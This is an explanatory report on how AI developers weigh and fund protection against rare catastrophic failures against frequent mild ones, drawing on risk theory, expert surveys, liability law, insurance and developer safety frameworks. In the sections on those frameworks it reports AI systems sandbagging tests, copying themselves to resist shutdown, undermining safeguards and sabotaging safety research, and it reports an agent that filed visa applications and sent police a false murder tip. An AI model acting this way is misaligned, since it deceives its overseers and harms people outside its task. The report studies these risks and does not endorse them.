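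Cox finds that matrices can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than a random choice, when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as in the three-failure example. He concludes that a matrix's categories can't support an effective division of resources. A matrix with fewer severity levels or different cut-offs could instead favour the rare, severe failure.

### When the argument for a low number is wrong

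Sometimes an analyst calculates a very low probability from a theory or model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1%. The second term is 0.001 × 0.01, so the full probability is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, like C, its expected harm rises from $100 a year to $1 million. That is still too little to get any money alongside A and B. But if the argument had a 1% chance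 of being wrong, the probability would be 1 in 10,000, and the disaster would warrant as much money as C.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work contains errors. According to one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, though mostly in rounding and copying. These figures don't measure how often safety arguments fail, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of error hard to believe.

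An argument can fail because of an error in its calculations, its model or the theory behind it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their theory was sound, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, since nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

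The main case in *Probing the Improbable* is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that its yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far above the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody could have observed the alternative. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so fixing a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

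According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. When a calculated risk is that small, the chance of a flaw in the argument matters far more than the calculated number.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is almost zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than that it is lower, because almost any other value is higher. The correction therefore matters only for very low estimates and would make almost no difference to B's 10%.

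The probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how to do it. The 1% in the example is a guess, and the answer is proportional to it. Ord and colleagues suggest working backwards to find how low this probability would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The developer is right to give C no money only if C's yearly chance is below about 1 in 45,000. If the argument for a lower chance has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, C's yearly chance if the argument is wrong would have to be below about 2.2%. The developer can then ask whether anything supports such a figure.

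Independent arguments also help, because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to lose its support. Ord and colleagues recommend repeating calculations independently and having one team try to demonstrate the risk while another assesses it neutrally. Such checks seem rare in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. Only one person judged the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

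### How people judge rare events

Psychologists have found that people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of choices between gambles. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half had to discover them by clicking buttons on a screen. Each click showed one random outcome, and students could click as many times as they liked before making a choice that counted.

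In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking. Across the six problems, people chose as if they gave rare events too little weight when they learned from experience and too much when they read descriptions.

Much of the difference came from small samples. The median student clicked only 15 times, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Hertwig and colleagues explain that this is normal in small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, and an event has a 10% chance on each draw, 392 of them will see it less often than the expected two times and 323 will see it more often. The split becomes more lopsided as the event gets rarer and the sample gets smaller.

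Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, analysed more than 70,000 choices from this and later experiments. The average gap between the two groups was 9.7 percentage points. On the same measure, the gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a certain outcome but nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. Small samples were the main cause, and in 36% of trials people did not see every possible outcome. Some of the gap remained even when samples were accurate.

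These findings fit the worry that AI budgets neglect rare, severe failures. An engineer who has watched an agent handle thousands of requests without a disaster is learning from experience, while a board member who reads a report about AI-assisted cyberattacks is learning from a description. The engineer may therefore worry less than the board member, and each may think the other has misjudged the risk. But the experiments used small sums of money, and Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of 20% or less as rare, so the results don't show how people treat a chance of 1 in 10,000.

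In another experiment, Barron and Ursino found that people who had learned from experience gave rare events too little weight in their choices but overestimated their probabilities when asked. If the same is true of safety staff, their written estimates of C might be too high even while they act as if C will never happen. The neglect would then come from managers following their instincts instead of the estimates, and better estimates wouldn't fix it.

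Wiener explains why institutions have trouble with disasters that have never happened. Societies can learn to manage an ordinary shared problem, such as overfishing, by seeing the damage and trying again, but a global catastrophe may leave no second chance. People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and an unprecedented disaster provides none. This effect, which Wiener calls the unavailability heuristic, lowers the perceived probability. Mass numbing, in which people's concern fails to keep up with the number of potential victims, lowers the perceived severity. Expected harm depends on both, so estimates of it can be too low.

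Wiener sees the inability to learn from experience as a better argument for early precaution than uncertainty alone. He also observes that the public usually worries more than experts do about familiar, frightening risks but less about rare global ones, so a political system that responds to public concern would neglect the rare ones. But he warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, so he doesn't treat every alarming scenario as a reason to spend.

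### Estimates that are too high

Some errors give rare, severe failures too much weight. People thinking about a frightening outcome may ignore how unlikely it is, which Zeckhauser and Sunstein call probability neglect. Their example is children who miss Halloween because of extremely rare reports of razor blades in sweets. The reaction can increase the danger, as when people drive to avoid the small risk of flying. Yudkowsky notes that people greatly overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. A vivid story about an AI-designed virus could distort a budget in the same way, drawing attention away from duller failures that do more harm.

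Overestimates can also arise without any bias in the individual estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the person who picks that option overestimates its value by an average of 0.85.

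Rare, severe failures are especially prone to this because estimates of their expected harm are so uncertain. Suppose a developer's list includes 20 speculative catastrophes, each with a true expected harm of $1 million, too little to justify taking money from A and B. Each estimate is correct on average, but comes out at $10 million one time in 20 and at about $530,000 otherwise. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 looks as harmful as A and the developer spends money on it that should have gone to A and B.

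The usual correction is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation of how large such harms tend to be, and to rely more on the prior when the estimate is less certain. This works well when there is a long record of similar cases. For an unprecedented AI failure, the planner has to choose the prior by judgement, and setting it close to zero would bring back the neglect that the estimate was supposed to correct.

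### A survey of 272 experts

When records are short, an organization can ask experts. In the largest recent attempt for AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

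For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large damage to something like democracy. The experts did this first assuming that organizations carry on as they are, and again assuming that organizations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

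On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations carry on as they are. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. Weapons and cyberattacks came next among the most severe risks, at 21.0%. With precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

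These experts don't neglect catastrophe, but their answers may be too high. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through invitations, nominations by other participants and a public self-nomination form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from 34 to 163 people who had chosen to work on that subject. Earlier research found that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

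Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the difference may come from the definition of a catastrophe, since one tournament required about 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues also report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is reasonable agreement for such an uncertain subject, but a tenfold difference is more than enough to change who gets the money in the three-failure example.

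Adding the 24 percentages together would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a single disaster could involve several other categories. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but overlapping categories don't meet that condition. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability and warn against inferring that it is high.

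The average severity scores are even less useful for a budget, for the reasons Cox gives. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between developers all scored 3.49 out of 5, but their chances of catastrophe were 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6% respectively. False information scored nearly as high, at 3.44, although its chance of catastrophe was only 12.8%. On this scale, moving from level 1 to level 2 counts the same as moving from severe losses of up to $10 billion to catastrophic losses of more than $100 billion.

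Setting a budget also requires knowing how much harm the next dollar would remove, and the survey did not ask how well any particular safeguard would work. Each expert could imagine a different set of precautions at a different cost, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% does not establish that dangerous capabilities respond well to precautions. Saeri and colleagues add that risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall. They cite ISO 31000, an international risk-management standard, as advising organizations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Following that advice with the survey's figures would send money to large risks whether or not the money could reduce them.

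A developer can still use the survey to check its own estimates. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year. That figure covers AI systems worldwide, so suppose one developer accounts for a hundredth of it and the experts' estimates are ten times too high. The developer's share is then about 1 in 21,000 a year. With a loss of $100 billion, the expected harm is $4.7 million a year, which is enough for the failure to get some funding alongside A and B. If the estimates are instead a hundred times too high, the expected harm is about $470,000 a year and the failure gets no funding. The survey gives a developer good reason to question an estimate of one in a billion, but it doesn't show which of these two budgets is right.

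## Does a developer count losses it will not have to pay?

A developer can estimate C correctly and still budget no money for it, because most of the damage would fall on other people. If a court ordered a company worth $5 billion to pay for a $100 billion disaster, the company would pay $5 billion and go bankrupt, and the victims would bear the other $95 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes.

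Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works out how this affects decisions. Someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 just like one that creates a liability of $30,000. In Shavell's model, a company spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss of L. The best level of precaution for society minimizes

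x + p(x) × L

but a company with assets of only y, if it is indifferent to risk, minimizes

x + p(x) × y

A company that could not pay for all the damage it might cause takes too little care, and if its assets are small enough, it takes none. It also takes on projects it would avoid if it had to pay in full. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

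Suppose the developer in the three-failure example can lose at most $5 billion. Its expected losses from A and B are still $10 million a year each, but its expected loss from C is only $500,000 a year. The first dollar spent on C saves the company 25 cents, less than any dollar of the budget would save on A or B, so the whole $6 million goes to A and B, and $14.5 million of true expected harm remains. C gets money only if the company has more than about $22 billion to lose.

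A planner who counts all the harm gives each version of C in the table the same $2 million, but a company that counts only its own losses does not.

| Version of C | Yearly cost to a company with $5 billion | Money for C | What a company must have at stake before C gets any money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $1 billion | $10 million | $2.0 million | $220 million |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion | $5 million | $1.1 million | $2.2 billion |
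| 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 billion | $500,000 | $0 | $22 billion |
| 1-in-a-million chance of losing $10 trillion | $5,000 | $0 | $2.2 trillion |

Letting the company choose its own budget would not help. It would stop spending on a failure once another dollar saved it less than a dollar. If it had to pay for all of C's harm, it would spend about $3.2 million on C, but because it has only $5 billion to lose, it would spend nothing.

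The company has no reason to test for C either, because no result would change its budget. At worst, the perfect test described earlier would show that C has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year. With $5 billion at stake, the company's expected loss from C would then still be only $1 million a year.

### Which developers could pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks which AI developers a $20 billion liability would bankrupt. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, but the investors might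 have pulled out instead.

Trout concludes that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. But $20 billion is a fifth of C's loss, and even a company worth $3 trillion would count less than a third of the loss from a $10 trillion disaster. Companies may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout thinks this is becoming more likely as officials increasingly see the industry as vital to the economy and national security.

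### Harm that no court would assign to the developer

A company rich enough to pay for C would still budget nothing for C if it saw less than about a 22% chance that a court would make it pay. For some harms the chance is close to zero. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives political disinformation as an example. In another of its examples, Meta releases a model that anyone can download, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system that does damage. Meta would have contributed to that damage, but no court would plausibly hold it responsible.

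Other harms are too large for any court to remedy. Weil notes that a disaster could disrupt society so badly that the legal system stopped working, and nobody could sue after human extinction. The people running the company would suffer too, which gives them a reason to be careful about such disasters that the threat of a lawsuit can't, but their suffering would be a tiny part of the harm.

### Why a developer might count more of the harm

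Trout objects that Shavell's model leaves out future profits and everything people value besides money. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, far more than the cash it could have paid in damages. If C wiped out that value, the owners would lose more than the victims and would have ample reason to prevent it.

A disaster could also turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. But a careless developer would share the losses from such a backlash with its rivals, so it would count only its own part. Governments can act on smaller incidents too. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea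 for forcing AI companies* that the White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose such incidents immediately.

Employees also have some power, because they are hard to replace and California does not enforce contracts that stop them from joining a rival. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, but they were protesting the removal of Sam Altman as chief executive, not asking for more spending on safety.

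Founders may also care about harm they would never have to pay for. Sellers (2026) writes in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI. Even a fairly weak concern for others could change the budget. If the managers of the $5 billion company counted each dollar of unpaid harm as 18 cents or more, C would get some money. But strong convictions can also make a company less careful. Trout observes that people who think the race to build human-level AI will decide humanity's fate have a powerful reason to hurry.

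Competition encourages developers to fix some safety problems, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because those problems lose them customers. Trout argues that preventing rare catastrophes brings no comparable advantage, which would mean that commercial pressure favours A over C. The evidence for this is thin. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey of machine-learning experts' opinions, not of developers' spending. In the survey, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority, but fewer chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions.

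### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, just as a tiger's owner must pay if the tiger hurts someone. Kahn reports growing support for applying this rule to AI developers, but warns that it might not work and could limit the open release of models. Strict liability would raise the chance that a developer has to pay for C, but not the amount it can pay. The company with $5 billion would still treat C as a cost of $500,000 a year.

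Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that this rule can work better than strict liability for companies with limited assets, because they can escape liability by taking enough care. Suppose courts expected developers to spend $3.2 million on C, the amount at which another dollar prevents only a dollar of harm. A company with $40 billion to lose would spend $3.2 million to avoid liability under negligence, but only about $1.4 million under strict liability. With $5 billion to lose, it would spend nothing under either rule. Courts would also have to know how much care is enough. Trout says that in practice they compare a company with the rest of its industry, so if no developer guards against C, a court may not find any of them negligent.

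The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Even if it passed, a company could not pay more than it has, and a cyberattack that a model helped with at a user's request might not count as an unintended action.

### Damages for near misses

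Because a developer can't pay more than its assets, Weil proposes charging developers for disasters that could have happened but didn't. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial tricks or pressures people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer would pay each victim $20 million in punitive damages, plus the $100,000 in compensation.

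The same approach could bring C into the $5 billion company's budget. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an incident that could turn into C, and a 0.5% chance that each such incident does, which gives C its yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. A near miss would cost the developer 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million, which it can pay. Its expected payments come to about $10 million a year, so the budget includes the $2 million for C if the same safeguards prevent both the near misses and the disaster.

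The method fails if near misses are too rare. If they were only twice as common as C, each would call for damages of $50 billion, but the company could pay only $5 billion. C would then cost the company about $1 million a year on average, too little for it to budget any money for preventing C. Weil accepts this weakness, and also that the cheapest way to prevent small incidents might do little to prevent large ones.

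Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts usually require malice or recklessness to award them, and are reluctant to award many times the victims' losses. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

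Developers would have a reason not to disclose near misses, and they may not notice all of them. Kahn writes that Anthropic seems to have found the visa applications and the false tip only recently, while going back through its agents' logs.

### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to insure against it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that someone else would otherwise bear. A government can require insurance so that the company pays for the full expected harm through its premium. Weil proposes requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

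If $100 billion of cover were available at cost, C would add $10 million a year to the developer's premium. If the insurer can inspect the safeguards against C and adjust the premium to match, the first dollar spent on them lowers the premium by $5, and the developer spends the $2 million on them. If the insurer can't do this, C adds $10 million to the premium whatever the developer does, and the developer spends nothing on those safeguards.

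Insurance can therefore make matters worse if the insurer can't check a developer's safeguards. A developer with $50 billion at stake would spend $1.1 million on C without insurance, but nothing with full cover from such an insurer. The premium might still discourage it from deploying a risky system at all, which Shavell (2005) counts as a benefit in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Shavell also considers requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets. A minimum of $22 billion would give every developer enough at stake to fund C, but it would shut out smaller developers, including careful ones.

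No insurer sells $100 billion of cover to one company. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes, at 6–10% of the insured amount per year. Trout also expects that cover much above $500 million would probably be unavailable. At those prices, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, although C would account for only $30,000 of expected claims.

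Such an inflated price could strengthen the incentive. If the insurer cut the premium by a tenth because the developer had good safeguards against C, the developer would save between $1.8 million and $3 million a year, roughly enough to pay for the $2 million of safeguards. But this works only if the insurer is independent. Large companies often insure themselves through subsidiaries, and Trout would bar them from meeting the requirement that way.

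### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors instead of insurers. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest. If a specified AI disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. With an assumed expected loss of 2% a year and interest of 10–14%, five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

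Even $500 million is only 0.5% of C's loss. A planned surcharge based on an independent safety index would affect a developer's budget more. If safeguards against C lowered a developer's $10 million annual payment by a fifth, the developer would save $2 million a year. Without the surcharge, the bond would only move part of the loss from the developer to investors.

The bond also has to specify in advance what triggers payment. A court award of damages is an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set level, allows faster payment, but it is hard to choose one that reliably indicates a catastrophe. Investors may hesitate too, because a disaster that triggered the bond would probably also lower the value of their AI shares.

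### Sharing liability across the industry

Developers could also share the cost of disasters, as nuclear operators do in the United States. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited operators' liability and required them to buy insurance. A 1975 amendment requires all operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the first layer of insurance covers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI, in which developers would have strict but limited liability and would have to buy insurance. Trout's later article favours a mutual insurer owned by the developers, with cover of about $2 billion or more.

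Sharing losses gives developers a reason to watch one another, though it doesn't increase what a developer can pay for its own disaster. Suppose ten developers with $5 billion each agree to share the losses from C. A disaster at any one of them could cost the group $50 billion, so the group would want each member to spend $1.1 million on preventing C, although a member acting alone would spend nothing.

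The group would need a way to enforce this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which ordinary liability insurance had not prevented, American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects plants and recommends improvements. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to join the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout credits this system, backed by government regulators, with raising safety standards across the industry.

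Weil opposes copying the limit on liability because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which developers already have too little reason to prevent. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems.

### What insurers cover now

Until recently most business insurance did not mention AI, so insurers paid for many AI-related losses under general wording. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the organization that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional wording that excludes injury and damage arising from generative AI. Insurers worry that one error could lead to thousands of claims at once, and they have little loss history to use in setting prices.

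*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force by August and that insurers had no standard state-regulated product to replace the lost cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead adding explicit AI cover.

The new exclusions matter more for losses like A than for C. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies already excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits were far too low for a catastrophe. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic warned investors before selling shares to the public that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Losing cover for smaller claims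 could draw money away from preventing C, since a company that has to pay for A itself has more reason to prevent A.

### Pricing an event that has never happened

Trout argues that insurers price new dangers fairly well once they recognize them. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks, American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims. Trout treats figures above 90% as a sign that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims. Life insurers, which plan for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but property and cyber insurers, which had not recognized how a pandemic would affect them, lost heavily.

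Profitable years are weak evidence that an insurer has priced a very rare disaster correctly. An insurer that covered C for free would have no claims from it in 9,999 years out of 10,000. Cyber insurers also kept their losses down by excluding or limiting cover for many catastrophes. Life insurers could study past epidemics, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe.

Schwarcz and Wolff, whose work on cyber insurance Trout discusses, doubt that insurers can tell how risky a particular AI developer is. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked things, such as the company's size and the sector that uses its products. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage developers from deploying too much too soon, and that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain protections. A premium based on size would give a developer no reason to move any of the $6 million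 to C, because spending on C would not lower the premium. An insurer that made safeguards a condition of cover could give it a reason, if the insurer knew which safeguards worked.

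## How do AI developers choose which severe risks to test and fund?

Limited liability gives a developer little financial reason to prevent C, but the leading developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for preparing for disasters of this kind. Each company lists a few severe dangers, tests whether a model is capable enough to cause them, and strengthens the model's safeguards if it is. None of the frameworks describes dividing a budget by expected harm, and probability matters mainly when the companies judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

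### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | A disaster nobody can explain |
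| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | A danger without a good test |
| Severe | The harm could reach the level defined above | Failures like A and B |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost, or with so few resources, using the tools of about 2021 | An attack that is just as easy without AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy can prevent it | Slow damage that society can correct |

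Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It measures models' capabilities in these areas for every release the framework covers. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development.

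Developers can test for a capability instead of counting C directly, which would take 30,000 years of clean traffic. Such a test can show that a model could help cause a disaster, but not how likely anyone is to use it that way.

None of the five criteria sets a minimum probability. A causal path can count as plausible whether its chance is one in 100 or one in a billion. The colleague's imagined catastrophe could therefore make the list if someone could explain how AI would cause it and how to test for the capability. A and B are not severe enough, however often they happen. Even if B happened every week, its annual cost of $5.2 billion would fall far short of the threshold. C's $100 billion is also slightly less than "hundreds of billions", so C would qualify only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

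OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A severe risk can get onto this list without outranking refund errors, but work on it may still have to compete with work on those errors for staff and money.

### Dangers that are hard to measure

The "measurable" criterion could exclude exactly the failures that are hardest to test. OpenAI's answer is a second list, the "Research Categories", for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The 2025 version has five:

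- carrying out long sequences of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- deliberately doing badly in tests, known as sandbagging
- surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping someone to create a nuclear or radiological threat

For its research categories, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and publish summaries where it can. It also lists possible responses, such as assuming that a model's true ability is at the top of a cautious range if the model may be sandbagging. If a model has reached the High level in a tracked area and can also undermine safeguards, the case for those safeguards has to take that into account. But a research category has no capability threshold of its own that can hold up a release.

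OpenAI has already used these criteria to move some risks off its main list. An earlier version of its framework tracked "model autonomy" as a single category. In 2025, OpenAI kept self-improvement on the main list but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to the research list, because it thought its account of how they could cause harm was not yet mature enough.

Measurability is a reasonable criterion for deciding which evaluations to fund, since tests that almost never expose a flaw may not be worth their cost. It works poorly for choosing safeguards, because they can protect against dangers that nobody can measure. For example, restricting what an agent can access protects against a model that hides its abilities, even if no test can detect this. OpenAI's possible responses partly allow for such safeguards, but mostly for models that have already reached a threshold in a tracked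 area.

### Fifty deaths or $1 billion

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, has a much lower threshold. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. C clearly qualifies, but B, at $100 million, is only a tenth of the required size.

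To cover both Californian and European Union rules, OpenAI assesses cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. California also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks and to protect their models against theft.

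New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These laws make it harder for a developer to leave a failure like C off its list, but they do not set how much it must spend on each danger.

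A legal duty to assess a risk does not ensure that good tests exist. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion to company policies outside the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework covers it again as harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It uses these estimates to decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards or doesn't release the model. Expected harm is calculated from the same two estimates, but a planner following the expected-harm rule would also ask whether the same money would prevent more harm elsewhere. OpenAI mentions allocating resources when it describes its information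 security programme, but it calls the approach "risk-based" without explaining how it weighs one risk against another.

OpenAI also puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. It treats its test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, and it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. This protects against cutting a severe failure's share of the budget to zero because a pilot test found no sign of it, but it can also lead to heavy spending on a danger that does not exist.

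### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's original 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company had to have matching safeguards in place, and it implied that it would pause if it could not. In its February announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says these commitments pushed it to build better classifiers, filters that block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons.

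The thresholds have been hard to apply. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

According to Williams and Freund, the old system also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any developer that estimates its own risks has the same conflict of interest.

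Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They still think the change makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely.

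Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, lists four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being in a position to sabotage important work, such as safety research, in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating or greatly speeding up research, particularly on AI itself

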